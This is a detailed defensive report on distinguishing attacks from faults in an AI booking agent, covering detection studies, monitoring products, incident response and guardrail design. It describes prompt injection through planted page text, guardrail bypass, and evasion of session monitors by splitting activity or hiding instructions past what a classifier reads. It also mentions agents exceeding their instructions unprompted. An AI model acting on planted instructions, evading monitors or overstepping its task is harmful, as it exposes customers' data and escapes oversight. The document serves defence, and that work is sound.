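| Fault | 70% | 2% | 30% | 0.004 | 3% |
| Legitimate surge | 20% | 50% | 90% | 0.090 | 69% |

The clues are still strong evidence against a fault, but a surge is now the most likely cause. Wrenfield should next look for a clue that distinguishes a surge from an attack, such as whether the new customers pay for trips.

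### Mixed and third causes

An attack can cause a real fault. In the LiteLLM case, Claude Code correctly reported that a runaway loop had crashed the laptop, but its diagnosis was wrong because somebody had planted the code that started the loop. Capping the number of processes would have stopped the crashes but left that code in place, so an engineer who finds a mechanical failure also has to ask what caused it.

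Attackers can also exploit a fault they didn't cause. Suppose a release at noon disables the rule against opening other customers' bookings, and by three o'clock four accounts are reading strangers' itineraries. The start time is evidence of a faulty release, the accounts' activity is evidence of an attack, and both happened. The odds calculation can't represent this because it assumes a single cause, so Wrenfield should add "both" to its list of explanations. Finding a fault usually makes an attack less likely, because the fault already explains the evidence. But a failed guardrail makes a successful attack more likely, because attempts it used to stop now get through.

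Preparing for an attack can cause a fault. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare had an outage of about 25 minutes because of configuration changes meant to protect against a newly discovered vulnerability in React Server Components, a widely used web technology.

Security researchers produce traffic that looks like an attack, but they don't intend harm. To confirm the LiteLLM malware, the engineer downloaded the poisoned package again into an isolated environment. In the package index's logs, this download would have looked like another victim's. Similarly, a researcher testing Wrenfield's guardrails with permission would resemble the four hostile accounts, and the evidence to distinguish them would be outside the traffic, in a signed agreement or a registered test account. If a researcher doesn't have permission, their stated good intentions are hard to check, so Wrenfield should treat the activity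 as a possible attack until it has spoken to them.

Planted instructions, like those in the hotel description, can make an innocent user look hostile, because the misled agent's forbidden tool calls appear under that user's account. The attacker is whoever wrote the page, so Wrenfield should record the suspected attacker separately from the account.

An agent may also exceed its instructions without anyone prompting it to. This behavior needs its own label because nobody attacked the service and every component may have been working.

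### Whether traffic can reveal intent

A sceptic could object that the comparison is misguided, because an attack is defined by intent but the records contain only requests, times and errors. If a hostile script and a buggy one send identical requests from similar accounts, the likelihood ratio is 1, so no amount of that traffic will change the prior odds.

The operator can answer that choosing a response doesn't require certainty about intent. It requires a probability and the costs of being wrong. Let W be the cost of treating an innocent event as an attack, and M the cost of treating an attack as innocent. If p is the probability of an attack, the security response has the lower expected cost when

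```
p × M  >  (1 − p) × W,    that is, when  p  >  W / (W + M)
```

If overlooking an attack does four times as much harm as briefly restricting innocent accounts, a restriction is justified when the probability of an attack is above 20%. For Wrenfield's new accounts, the probability is 87%, or 28% after accounting for legitimate surges, and both estimates are above that threshold. Permanently closing innocent accounts would do far more harm than briefly restricting them. If closing them does nine times as much harm as overlooking an attack, the threshold is 90%, and neither estimate reaches it.

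This answer depends on likelihoods that an operator can estimate only roughly. Wrenfield's attack figures come from attacks that somebody noticed, which were probably cruder than the rest. An attacker who learns that new accounts attract attention can buy old ones, which would make the ratio of 20 out of date. Wrenfield can test how much such errors matter by changing the ratios. Halving both, to 10 and 1.5, lowers the two-cause estimate from 87% to 63%, which still justifies a brief restriction. If a plausible change would reverse the decision, the operator should look for another clue before doing anything that is hard to undo.

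A 28% chance of an attack can justify slowing an account down for an hour, but the sceptic is right that it doesn't justify telling a customer's employer that the customer is a thief. Wrenfield would need evidence about the person to make that accusation, such as payment records, messages or an admission.

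## What detectors that read whole sessions can and cannot see

Suppose someone gets past Wrenfield's guardrails and reads one stranger's itinerary. The session makes the usual eight tool calls and completes without a timeout or a guardrail firing, so none of the four signals changes noticeably. To find this session, Wrenfield has to examine what the agent sent to its tools and what came back.

A session classifier automatically scores each session from its trace, and the operator flags every session whose score passes a threshold. This identifies particular sessions, whereas an hourly count of events can only show the hour in which something went wrong. But most classifiers have to learn from examples of attacked sessions, and few companies have many of them.

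Lowering the threshold raises both recall (the share of attacked sessions that the classifier flags) and the false positive rate (the share of honest sessions that it flags). Plotting recall against the false positive rate for every threshold gives a curve. The area under this curve, called the AUROC, is the chance that a random attacked session scores higher than a random honest one. If two attacked sessions score 0.9 and 0.6, and three honest ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the attacked session scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

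### Text and metadata

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tests how well classifiers detect attacks with and without the text of tool calls. Its main data set, RAS-Eval, has 80 tasks in areas such as calendars, file management and web search, with 605 benign sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. In the attacked sessions, an adversary altered the agent's inputs to its tools, the tools' outputs, or both (82% of cases).

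For each tool call, the metadata version of the classifier received the tool's name, a number computed from the inputs, and the length of the output. The text version received embeddings of the inputs and outputs. Zavrak fed these to graph networks, which link each call to the next one and to later calls that reuse its output. Simpler classifiers received only the average and maximum of the embeddings over the session.

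| Input | Classifier | AUROC on RAS-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Graph network | 0.640 |
| Text | Neural network without links | 0.896 |
| Text | Graph network | 0.917 |
| Text | Logistic regression | 0.917 |
| Text | Tree ensemble (XGBoost) | 0.975 |

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, matched the best graph network. Most of the evidence was therefore in the text, and the links between calls added little. The metadata figure is imprecise, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 over three runs, but the gap is much larger.

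These scores come from tests on tasks that the classifiers had not seen in training. Zavrak trained them on 70% of the tasks, used 10% to decide when to stop training, and tested on the remaining 20%. If sessions are instead assigned at random, the same task appears in both training and testing, and a classifier can score well by learning which tools go with which task, without recognising attacks. Random assignment raised the metadata AUROC from 0.640 to 0.898. With text, it raised the AUROC from 0.891 to 0.992 for the same type of graph network. Wrenfield should therefore test a classifier on kinds of request that were left out of its training. Otherwise it won't know how well the classifier will work once the agent starts handling a new kind of request, such as booking trains.

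Detection also depended on what the attacker changed. In one run, the graph network caught 87% of the sessions with both inputs and outputs altered and 82% of those with only outputs altered. When only the inputs were altered, it caught 37%, or 21 of 57 sessions. With so few sessions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 50%. According to Zavrak, the rate was lower because changing a single value, such as a file path, barely changes the embedding. The stranger's itinerary is an example, because the session differs from an honest one only in the booking number. A rule that checks who owns the booking would catch it more reliably than any of these classifiers.

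The attacks in RAS-Eval may also have been unusually easy to recognise. All of them targeted one language model, glm-4-flash, while the honest sessions came from eight models, so a classifier may have partly learned that model's style. Zavrak showed that metadata could not identify the model, but could not rule out that the text did. On a second data set, ATBench, which has 999 short sessions and subtler attacks, the best AUROC was only 0.784. The embeddings also covered only the first 512 characters of each input and output. If someone planted instructions at the end of a long hotel description, the classifier would not receive them and could detect the attack only through what the agent did next.

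### Why volume signals still matter

Volume signals may still be useful despite the poor result for metadata. RAS-Eval's attacks change what passes between an agent and its tools within a session, and none of them is a flood of queries, a retry storm or a copying campaign. Zavrak's metadata also left out times, accounts and counts across sessions, which the four signals rely on.

The text classifiers would be poor at detecting floods. Repeating a call doesn't change an average or a maximum, so a session with one flight search gives the tree ensemble the same input as a session with that search and result repeated 100 times. If someone sends 5,000 ordinary flight searches in separate sessions, each one is harmless when judged by itself. The timeout rate and query concentration can reveal such an attack even if nobody reads the text.

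### From test scores to alerts

At the threshold Zavrak used, the tree ensemble flagged 92.7% of attacked sessions and 7.1% of unattacked ones. Suppose one Wrenfield session in 1,000 is attacked, or 10 an hour. Each hour, the ensemble would flag about 9 of them, along with 709 unattacked sessions. By Axelsson's base-rate formula, about 1.3% of its alerts would be real. In RAS-Eval, where 86% of sessions are attacked, about 99% of alerts would be real at the same two rates.

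For half of Wrenfield's alerts to be real at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall from 7.1% to 0.093%. A stricter threshold would lower the rate but miss more attacks. RAS-Eval is too small to show how many more, because at a rate of 0.093% its 605 honest sessions would produce less than one false alarm on average. The AUROC doesn't show this either, because it summarizes performance across all thresholds, including many that would flag thousands of honest customers an hour.

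### Learning what normal sessions look like

An operator who knows of few attacks can try to describe normal behaviour instead. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) arranges an agent's tools in levels by the order in which normal sessions use them, then cuts each session into short sequences that run down the levels. A language model summarises the conditions under which each sequence occurs. TraceAegis flags a new session if it contains an unfamiliar sequence, or a familiar one under the wrong conditions. For example, an agent that directs patients to hospital departments might follow its usual steps but send someone with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

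The tests used this clinic agent and one that files purchase requests, each with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal sessions. Half of the abnormal sessions had an unfamiliar order of calls, and the other half had a familiar order with inconsistent content. The best F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alerts that are real, was 0.965 for the clinic and 0.936 for purchasing. Without TraceAegis's rules, the language model DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.85 on the clinic sessions. The weakest model scored only 0.739 on purchasing, even with the rules.

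Both agents were simulated and followed a fairly fixed workflow, which suits a method based on the order of calls. Travellers ask for changes in many orders, and if Wrenfield added a train search, the first sessions to use it would contain unfamiliar sequences, and the detector could flag them all. The scores imply that half of the test sessions were abnormal, so the F1 would be far lower in ordinary traffic, where abnormal sessions are rarer. In a further test on a technology company's production agent, TraceAegis caught 132 of the 140 abnormal sequences (94%) that the company's own testers had planted, but that rate doesn't show how often the company's ordinary work would raise an alert.

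In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created anomalies by altering successful runs. At a chosen step, they inserted a reasoning mistake, a wrong action, a pointless loop or a reason to stop that the agent then ignored, and had a language model write the rest of the run. This gave them 63,484 runs, half of them anomalous, with the step of each error recorded. A small language model trained on these runs reached an F1 of 81.8%. In 53.8% of cases, it identified the faulty step and gave a roughly matching description of the error. No model in the comparison without this training passed 10% on that measure.

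These comparison models were all small, the largest with 8 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show that today's leading models would do as badly. Training and testing also shared tasks, the problem that inflated the scores on Zavrak's random splits. But when the researchers left one domain, tasks in simulated physical surroundings, out of training and tested on it, the F1 was 83.1%, almost the same as the 83.8% with that domain included. The score for finding the exact step was lower and dropped more, from 52.5% to 38.3%. A language model wrote the later part of every anomalous run, so the detector may have learned to recognise that model's writing.

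The errors TrajAD was tested on are mistakes rather than attacks, so its scores don't show how well it would find an intruder. Its main attraction for an operator is that it can check a session at intervals and return the agent to the step before the error. But each extra check can raise another false alarm. If each check wrongly stops 1% of error-free sessions, eight independent checks would wrongly stop 7.7% of them.

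### A detector that called nothing benign

A language model can do well on security questions and still be a poor detector. In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 80,851 examples, including 35,026 synthetic traces in OpenTelemetry's format. Its score on 70 multiple-choice questions about security rose from 43% to 74%. Del Rosario then had it label 15 malicious and 15 benign traces as benign, suspicious or malicious. It labelled 9 of the malicious traces as malicious, but also 10 of the benign ones, a false positive rate of 66.7%. It labelled the other 11 traces suspicious and none benign.

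In one false alarm, an agent queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report, which the model described as data theft. When another agent read a password file and sent it to an attacker's website, the model labeled the trace only "suspicious". Telling the model that most business workflows are benign and showing it an example did not change any of the totals.

Del Rosario blames the training data, which he estimates was about 90% focused on attacks, although by his own breakdown nearly a quarter of the examples concerned general helpfulness or factual accuracy. His explanation is plausible, since the model had seen few ordinary workflows, but it remains unproven because he did not retrain the model on balanced data. The 66.7% is a rough figure because it is based on only 15 benign traces. He recommends the model only for monitoring with human review.

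If one session in 1,000 is attacked, the base-rate formula gives the following shares for these results. The false positive rates for TraceAegis are calculated from its published scores.

| Detector and data | Recall | False positive rate | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zavrak, tree ensemble, RAS-Eval | 92.7% | 7.1% | 1.3% |
| Zavrak, random forest, ATBench | 61.3% | 21.1% | 0.3% |
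| TraceAegis, clinic | 96.3% | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| TraceAegis, purchasing | 93.3% | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| Del Rosario | 60.0% | 66.7% | 0.09% |

An alert from the detector in the last row would slightly lower the estimated probability of an attack. Alerts from the other detectors raise it, in the best case 28-fold, but none of these detectors is accurate enough for Wrenfield to send its alerts straight to a person.

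### Google's layered detector

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, in private preview since September 2026, runs a lightweight statistical pass over all sessions to flag unusual ones, which a language model then reads in depth. Google Cloud describes a further layer that examines individual tool calls and their parameters. Each finding includes a severity, a plain-language explanation and recommended actions.

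*Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a tool that lists a company's inventory. A user asks for 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly, starting further down the list each time, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. The session may produce no errors and break no explicit policy, but the pattern of calls is unusual.

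Suppose Wrenfield builds a similar system. The first pass flags 60% of attacked sessions and 2% of honest ones, and the language model then flags 90% of the attacked sessions it reads and 5% of the honest ones:

| Sessions in an hour | Attacked | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 10 | 9,990 |
| After the first pass | 6 | 200 |
| After the language model | 5.4 | 10 |

About 35% of the final alerts are real attacks, compared with 1.3% for the tree ensemble. But the system catches only 54% of attacks, and even a perfect language model could not raise that above 60%, because the other 40% of attacked sessions never reach it.

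The first pass misses sessions with ordinary statistics, such as the one with the stranger's itinerary. An attacker can also make unusual behaviour look ordinary by splitting it across sessions. Retrieving a catalogue of 5,000 items, 100 at a time, takes 50 calls. These stand out in one session, but 50 sessions with one call each look like 50 customers browsing. The July campaign against OpenAI, with an average of four prompts per user, would be hard to find for the same reason. A detector of this kind needs to be paired with a count across accounts.

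Wrenfield could estimate how many attacks its first pass misses by also sending a random 1% of the unflagged sessions to the language model. That would add 98 sessions an hour, containing about one missed attack a day. But at a false positive rate of 5%, the model would also flag nearly 120 sessions a day that contain no attack. The sample would be useful for estimating the miss rate over a month or two, but too noisy for daily alerts.

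Google has since added a detector for wasted tokens, which in a test helped catch many wasteful sessions that its general system missed. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google previews a tool to catch AI assistants running up your bills*, reports that Google simulated reviews of legal documents, some routine, some demanding but legitimate, and some designed to run up token use. Adding the detector raised the share of wasteful sessions caught from 29% to 76%, with no additional false alarms on the demanding work. The detector looks for signs such as a sharp rise in tokens across replies, and Google's Gemini model then reads the exchange to judge whether the work is legitimate. This second step is necessary because a law firm's long contract review and an endless rewriting loop can use the same number of tokens.

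The test covered one kind of work and used simulated misuse, and the detector still missed nearly a quarter of the wasteful sessions. The checks run about two minutes behind the conversation. Most Wrenfield sessions would have ended by then, so the detector could report a wrongful booking but not prevent it. Zavrak's classifier has the same limitation because it needs the complete session.

### What reading costs

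If the transcript of a Wrenfield session runs to 5,000 tokens, a language model would have to read 50 million tokens an hour to cover all 10,000 sessions. The agent itself makes nine model calls per session, each reading at least 2,000 tokens, so at the same price per token the extra reading would raise the input bill by at most about a quarter. Reading only the 206 sessions flagged by the first pass would take about a million tokens an hour, which makes layering attractive. Zavrak's classifiers avoid most of this cost because they use a small embedding model instead of a large language model.

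They do need labelled attacks, though. On RAS-Eval, a graph network reached an AUROC of 0.94 with all the labels and 0.80 with a tenth of them, which was roughly 350 sessions, 300 of them attacked. If one session in 1,000 were attacked, someone at Wrenfield would have to read about 300,000 sessions to find 300 attacks. Zavrak also tried training first on honest sessions alone, which any company has plenty of, but this did not reduce the number of labels needed. Wrenfield could stage attacks on a test copy of its agent, but the classifier might then recognise only those attacks.

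Google's detector also creates a privacy risk, because it works only if the operator records users' prompts and the agent's responses, which OpenTelemetry recommends leaving out by default. At Wrenfield, this text can reveal who is travelling to a hospital, a job interview or a confidential merger meeting. Storing it also gives intruders something new to steal. An operator who can't store or inspect the text has to rely on metadata, which gave an AUROC of 0.64 in Zavrak's tests.

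The conflict between detection and privacy has already affected which models companies can use. Anthropic argues that some attacks can be detected only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works. From 9 June 2026, it therefore required some customers with zero data retention, under which the supplier stores no prompts or responses, to let it store both for its most capable models. It said that by default none of its staff could read the conversations. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data conflicted with privacy rules.

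Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November (Kovacs 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). Customers still have to store the data for Anthropic's automated systems to check, but they store it in their own cloud accounts and decide how long to keep it. The Stack notes that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month before Anthropic's announcement. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that alerts now go to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads them. The customer gains privacy but needs staff to handle the alerts, including the false ones.

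Deleting the text quickly limits the damage from a theft but leaves investigators with less evidence. In the July campaign against OpenAI, more than three weeks passed between the first low-level activity and the burst of prompts. A company that deleted everything after seven days would have had no text from the first two weeks to compare with the burst.

Some attacks leave evidence outside the conversation. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists alerts for programs and commands that run in an agent's container, such as a search for private keys or passwords. An operator can watch for those commands without storing what users wrote. This monitoring works better for a coding agent with shell access than for a booking agent, whose harmful actions look like ordinary bookings.

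Wrenfield could instead replace names and booking numbers with codes before it stores the text. The same name or number must always get the same code, so that an investigator can follow one booking through several sessions. Each code also needs a note of whether the booking belongs to the account that asked for it. Without that note, the stored session with the stranger's itinerary would look the same as one where a traveller checked their own.

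## How the response differs for an attack and a fault

A bad release and an intrusion can look the same on Wrenfield's dashboard for the first ten minutes, but they call for nearly opposite responses. An engineer who suspects a fault wants to undo the latest change and tell customers what went wrong, while one who suspects an attack wants to keep every record and tell the attacker as little as possible.

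### Before anyone knows the cause

Suppose missing an attack causes Wrenfield a loss of 100 units (M) and treating a fault as an attack causes a loss of 10 (W). By the rule W / (W + M), Wrenfield should act as if it were under attack once the probability of an attack passes 10/110, or about 9%. An outage has a 10% chance of being an attack before anyone has found evidence of its cause, so the rule already favours precautions. The expected loss is 9 units with precautions (90% of 10) and 10 without them (10% of 100).

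That result holds only while the precautions are cheap. Few steps prevent all the harm of an attack either, so each has its own threshold, with the harm it would prevent in place of M. With invented but plausible costs:

| Step | Cost if there is no attack | Harm prevented if there is one | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the traces | 0.1 | 20 | 0.5% |
| Restrict one risky tool for half an hour | 2 | 60 | 3% |
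| All the easily undone steps together | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Suspend 200 accounts | 100 | 80 | 56% |
| Close the accounts for good | 900 | 100 | 90% |

Wrenfield should save the traces first, because later steps can destroy them. The Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards body OASIS, recommends in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) making forensic copies before containment and documenting every containment action. Investigators need the prompts, the settings, the logs of outside tools and the model's raw output. A rerun can't replace that output because, as Microsoft points out, the same prompt may produce something different the next day. The copies also need little storage. At 5,000 tokens a session, an hour of Wrenfield's transcripts is about 200 megabytes of text. Wrenfield should pause automatic deletion at the same time.

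A release freeze keeps a second change from obscuring the timing of the first. The freeze should cover prompts, guardrail settings and any baseline that retrains itself, but it should allow rollbacks.

The next step is to limit the riskiest tools. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises making containment reversible. If an agent seems to be misusing its tools, the Centre suggests disabling them or switching to read-only versions, and requiring approval for high-impact actions. The limit has to fit the harm, though, because read-only access would not stop an intruder who wants to read strangers' itineraries.

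Assistants at Wrenfield's corporate customers often open trips that colleagues booked from other accounts. An emergency switch could restrict the booking tool to trips booked by the same account. If 200 sessions an hour open a colleague's trip, half an hour of this restriction would disrupt 100 sessions, while shutting down the agent would disrupt all 5,000. Japan's AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) recommends isolating the smallest possible unit. It warns that teams who can stop a system but can't see what is wrong with it tend to stop too much.

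Temporary restrictions become harmful if everyone forgets to lift them. In the third revision of SP 800-61, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the US standards agency NIST suggests deciding in advance how long a containment measure should last. Wrenfield's switch turns itself off after 30 minutes unless someone renews it.

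### Repairing a fault

If the trouble began with a release, a rollback is usually the quickest repair, as it was for the Codex guardrail in July. Checking that it worked takes more than one test run, because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run. If the bad release made the agent cancel the wrong booking in one run out of 20, a single test run would have a 95% chance of being clean even with the fault still present. The chance that every run is clean despite the fault drops below 5% only after 59 runs.

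When a tool is failing, Wrenfield's software should wait longer before each new attempt and choose the exact delay at random. Otherwise all the failed calls come back at the same moment. A common formula is

```
wait before retry n  =  random time from 0 to min( cap, base × 2ⁿ⁻¹ )
```

With a base delay of two seconds, the first retry waits up to two seconds, the second up to four and the third up to eight. This spreads the calls out but doesn't add capacity. If the flight search fails for two and a half minutes, 333 searches need a retry. The tool can handle 9,900 calls an hour and already receives 8,000, so it needs more than ten minutes to clear the extra 333, which is longer than most travellers will wait.

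The alternative is load shedding, which means turning some requests away at once. Suppose a retry storm has left 2,000 calls in the supplier's queue, and Wrenfield has now switched retries off. Until the queue is almost empty, every new search times out anyway:

| New searches turned away | Time to clear the queue | Searches lost meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63 minutes | 8,400 |
| Half | 20 minutes | 2,700 |
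| All | 12 minutes | 1,600 |

Refusing every search for 12 minutes therefore loses far fewer searches than trying to serve them all. Wrenfield should turn away new sessions first, because a traveller is worse off if the agent has moved their flight but not their hotel than if they have to come back later.

Switching to a second supplier can restore service sooner if that supplier has enough capacity. If it can handle only 3,000 searches an hour, sending it all 8,000 would make it fail too. Switching to another company's language model also changes how often guardrails fire and how many tasks finish, so Wrenfield would need to collect new baselines.

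Customers should hear about a fault early and in some detail, since they may otherwise look for it in their own systems. On the evening of 2 June 2026, OpenAI's servers wrongly rejected Codex requests for a little over two hours with status code 429, "too many requests". Customers could easily have blamed their own quota. OpenAI (2026) published the times and symptoms of the fault. The incident is an exception to the rule of thumb that a wave of 429s points away from a fault.

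### Stopping an attack

If an intruder is using a stolen key, Wrenfield revokes it and gives the customer a new one through a contact it already knows, because the intruder may control the email address on the account. Revoking a key may not end running sessions, so an engineer has to stop those as well. If the intruder could have reached the agent's own credentials for the booking system, those need replacing too.

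Linked accounts should lose access together. If the link is doubtful, throttling the accounts does less damage than cutting them off. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, recommends throttling or temporarily disabling access for accounts with unusual query volumes. Limiting Wrenfield's four hostile accounts to three sessions an hour each, just above the average customer's use, would cut their attempts from 200 an hour to 12, and an honest customer caught by mistake could still change a flight.

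Withdrawing the tool permission the attack depends on also stops accounts that nobody has linked yet. It may be the more important of the two steps, because the list of linked accounts is rarely complete at first.

Next, an investigator has to find out what the intruder took. The agent's replies may not show everything, because the agent may have read a booking without repeating it. The investigator should list every booking that the tool returned to the hostile accounts, then search the other accounts for the same pattern. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can lead a team to underestimate an incident, which then continues on other targets. If the intruder read personal data, legal reporting deadlines may apply. These differ between countries and industries, so the Coalition for Secure AI advises involving lawyers.

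Wrenfield should send suspected attackers the same vague message whatever the reason for the refusal, because naming the rule that triggered it helps them write the next attempt. OWASP also suggests removing details from documentation that could help attackers, such as internal prompts and the addresses of interfaces. An honest customer who gets a vague message can't tell what to change, so it should at least include how to reach support.

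Watching an intruder for a while can reveal their methods and other accounts. An hour of watching the four accounts would expose one or two itineraries if the guardrail blocks 99.3% of attempts, and about 20 if it blocks 90%. Some organisations instead redirect the attacker to an isolated copy of the system. Nelson and colleagues advise discussing this with lawyers first, and caution that the delay gives the attacker time to compromise other systems. A copy of Wrenfield's booking system filled with invented trips would reduce the risk to customers but take days to build, so redirection is an option only for a company that already has such a copy.

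### Updating a guardrail from a few examples

Once the immediate danger is over, the defender has to update the guardrail to recognise the attack. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works when the defender has seen very few examples. It used six kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get forbidden answers out of a model) against three language models protected by an input guardrail.

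A language model wrote 1,000 imitations of each kind of observed jailbreak, aimed at other harmful requests. Of the five ways the researchers tried to use these imitations, the best was to train the guardrail further on them, mixed with harmless requests. With one observed example of each kind, this training reduced the attacks' success rate by an average of 99.6%. It reduced the success rate of variants the guardrail had not seen, such as Morse code in place of a Caesar cipher, by 93.6%. Filters that search for fixed text patterns reduced the original attacks' success rate more than 15-fold, but did much worse on the variants. Generating more imitations greatly improved the best method.

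The updated guardrail refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. But the researchers had set its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged, and they took the harmless requests for training and testing from the same collection of chats. They acknowledge that this may explain part of the result. A travel company's requests look different from those chats, so the guardrail might block more of them.

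The experiment's target models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, are long out of date, and its attackers wanted harmful text, whereas Wrenfield's intruder wants somebody's booking. But the gap between 99.6% and 93.6% still matters. If an attack originally worked half the time, a variant would work 3.2% of the time after the update, and the attacker would fail about 30 times on average before getting through. Such an update gives defenders time to repair the underlying weakness, which at Wrenfield is the missing check on who may open a booking.

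The method also assumes that the defender can identify successful attacks afterwards, which requires saved traces. The same traces can protect customers from a bad update. Suppose the new guardrail wrongly blocks 0.5% of sessions. That would raise triggers from 100 to 150 an hour, still below the alert limit of 160. Replaying a saved hour of honest sessions through the old and new guardrails would reveal the problem before the release.

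### Steps that help in one case and harm in the other

| Step | If the cause is a fault | If the cause is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Loosen the guardrail | Honest requests get through again | The intruder gets through |
| Restart or rebuild servers | Often restores service | Can erase evidence |
| Roll back the release | Removes the bug | Can reopen a hole that the release closed |
| Suspend the accounts involved | Locks out innocent customers | Shuts out the intruder |
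| Publish the details | Saves customers time | Helps the attacker adapt |

When triggers triple and customers complain, letting support staff approve individual requests is a safer way to help blocked customers than loosening the guardrail. If the 200 extra triggers come from the four hostile accounts, switching off the rule for an hour would expose up to 200 itineraries instead of one or two.

Restarting or rebuilding machines often fixes a fault, but it can destroy evidence of an attack. In June 2025, a routine update caused an outage at OpenAI, and ChatGPT's error rate reached about 35% on the morning of the outage. OpenAI rebuilt affected virtual machines from clean images and later used automation to restart the rest, which were the right steps for a fault. If an intruder had caused the errors, rebuilding the machines could have erased the files and running programs that showed how the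 intruder got in. Copying the disk and memory of one or two affected machines first would save most of that evidence and delay the repair only a little.

Mistaken account suspensions can be hard to undo. On 5 June 2026 OpenAI wrongly suspended some of its users, and Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) reproduces the company's status updates. OpenAI began investigating at 13:26 UTC, acknowledged the incorrect suspensions at 15:19 and announced a full recovery at 16:09. Three hours later it reopened the incident to address effects on subscriptions and credits. At 20:53 it said that everyone affected should have received an email, but at 21:19 it was finding more affected users. OpenAI closed the incident at 06:16 the next morning, almost 17 hours after it began investigating.

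OpenAI's updates give neither the cause nor the number of accounts, so outsiders can't tell whether an abuse detector misfired. They do show that the repair took more than restoring access, since the suspensions had side effects in other systems and finding everyone affected took hours. Wrenfield can prepare for the same mistake by ensuring that a suspended account keeps its trips and subscription. It should also log each suspension with the rule that caused it, so that one search finds every customer wrongly suspended.

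OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a milder measure, in which the company may temporarily limit access to its models with advanced cybersecurity skills while it reviews suspicious activity. The system may also flag legitimate security work. If an organisation uses safety identifiers, OpenAI can limit a single user instead of the whole organisation, after human review and warnings. Anyone who needs access back before the seven-day period ends can appeal to support.

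This practice fits the cost rule better than closing accounts does, because it is narrow and ends automatically. Seven days is still a long time for a company whose product depends on the model, and an appeal helps only if support answers quickly.

### Failing open or closed

When a guardrail stops responding, the software must either let requests through unchecked (fail open) or block them (fail closed). OpenAI advises developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to fail closed when review is unavailable. For a booking agent, the best choice depends on the tool.

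Let q be the share of calls that the guardrail would rightly have stopped, H the harm from letting one of them through, and B the cost of blocking a good call. Failing open is cheaper when

```
q × H  <  (1 − q) × B,    that is, when  H / B  <  (1 − q) / q
```

If one booking lookup in 1,000 is hostile, Wrenfield should fail open unless allowing a hostile lookup does more than 999 times the harm of blocking an honest one. While the four accounts are active, about one lookup in 50 is hostile, and the threshold drops to 49 times. If exposing an itinerary is 200 times as bad as turning away an honest traveller, Wrenfield should fail open on an ordinary day and fail closed during the attack.

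An attacker may also overload a guardrail on purpose because they know it fails open. Hostile calls are then more common during the outage than before it, so the ordinary value of q is too low. Tools that touch private data or money should therefore fail closed by default, or fall back on a simpler check:

| Tool | When its guardrail doesn't answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flight search | Fail open | It accepts only places and dates, and returns public information |
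| General web search | Fail closed | A query can carry private data to an outside site |
| Booking lookup | Allow only trips booked by the same account | A fixed rule can stand in for the classifier |
| Changes and cancellations | Hold for approval by a person | The traveller can usually wait a few minutes |
| Refunds and payments | Fail closed | Money is hard to get back |

Sorting tools into "read" and "write" isn't enough. The web search, for example, changes nothing in Wrenfield's systems, but an agent following planted instructions could use it to send out a traveller's passport number.

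Human approval works only for short outages. Most of Wrenfield's 9,000 completed sessions an hour end in a change to a booking, so staff would be thousands of requests behind within an hour. For longer outages, the company needs a second guardrail or fixed rules that don't depend on the same supplier.

### What the published guides cover

No single guide covers the whole problem. The NIST guide, by Nelson and colleagues, is the most widely used and has the narrowest scope. It covers only adverse cybersecurity events, which excludes an ordinary bad release. It also omits detailed instructions, because the details change too often and vary too much for a single static document. Its guidance on reporting and evidence still applies to agents, including the point that many incidents don't need formal chain-of-custody procedures.

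The NIST guide recommends verifying that a cybersecurity incident has occurred before estimating its severity. That order makes sense for measures that take a lot of effort, but it is too slow for those that take little. Copying the traces, for example, is worthwhile even at a 0.5% probability of an incident, long before anyone can verify one.

Guides for AI systems include incidents without an attacker. OWASP counts any event in which an AI system's behaviour leads to harmful or unintended results. One of its examples is an Air Canada chatbot that gave a passenger false information about bereavement fares, after which a tribunal ordered the airline to pay compensation. Kumakaw's *Expect the unexpected*, a set of slides from Google's Trust & Safety team, separates cybersecurity incidents from AI incidents, which concern a model's output and logic. That division helps responders choose which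 specialists to call, but it doesn't separate attacks from faults, because a planted instruction and a badly written prompt can both make an agent cancel the wrong trip.

The Coalition for Secure AI gives the most specific advice on containment. For agents, it recommends disabling tools and tightening permissions. For systems that remember earlier conversations, it recommends resetting the memory. This would erase both a planted instruction and the evidence of it, so Wrenfield has to copy the memory first. Some of the advice assumes more access than Wrenfield has. For example, only the supplier can copy the model's weights, so Wrenfield has to record the model's name and version and ask the supplier to keep its own logs.

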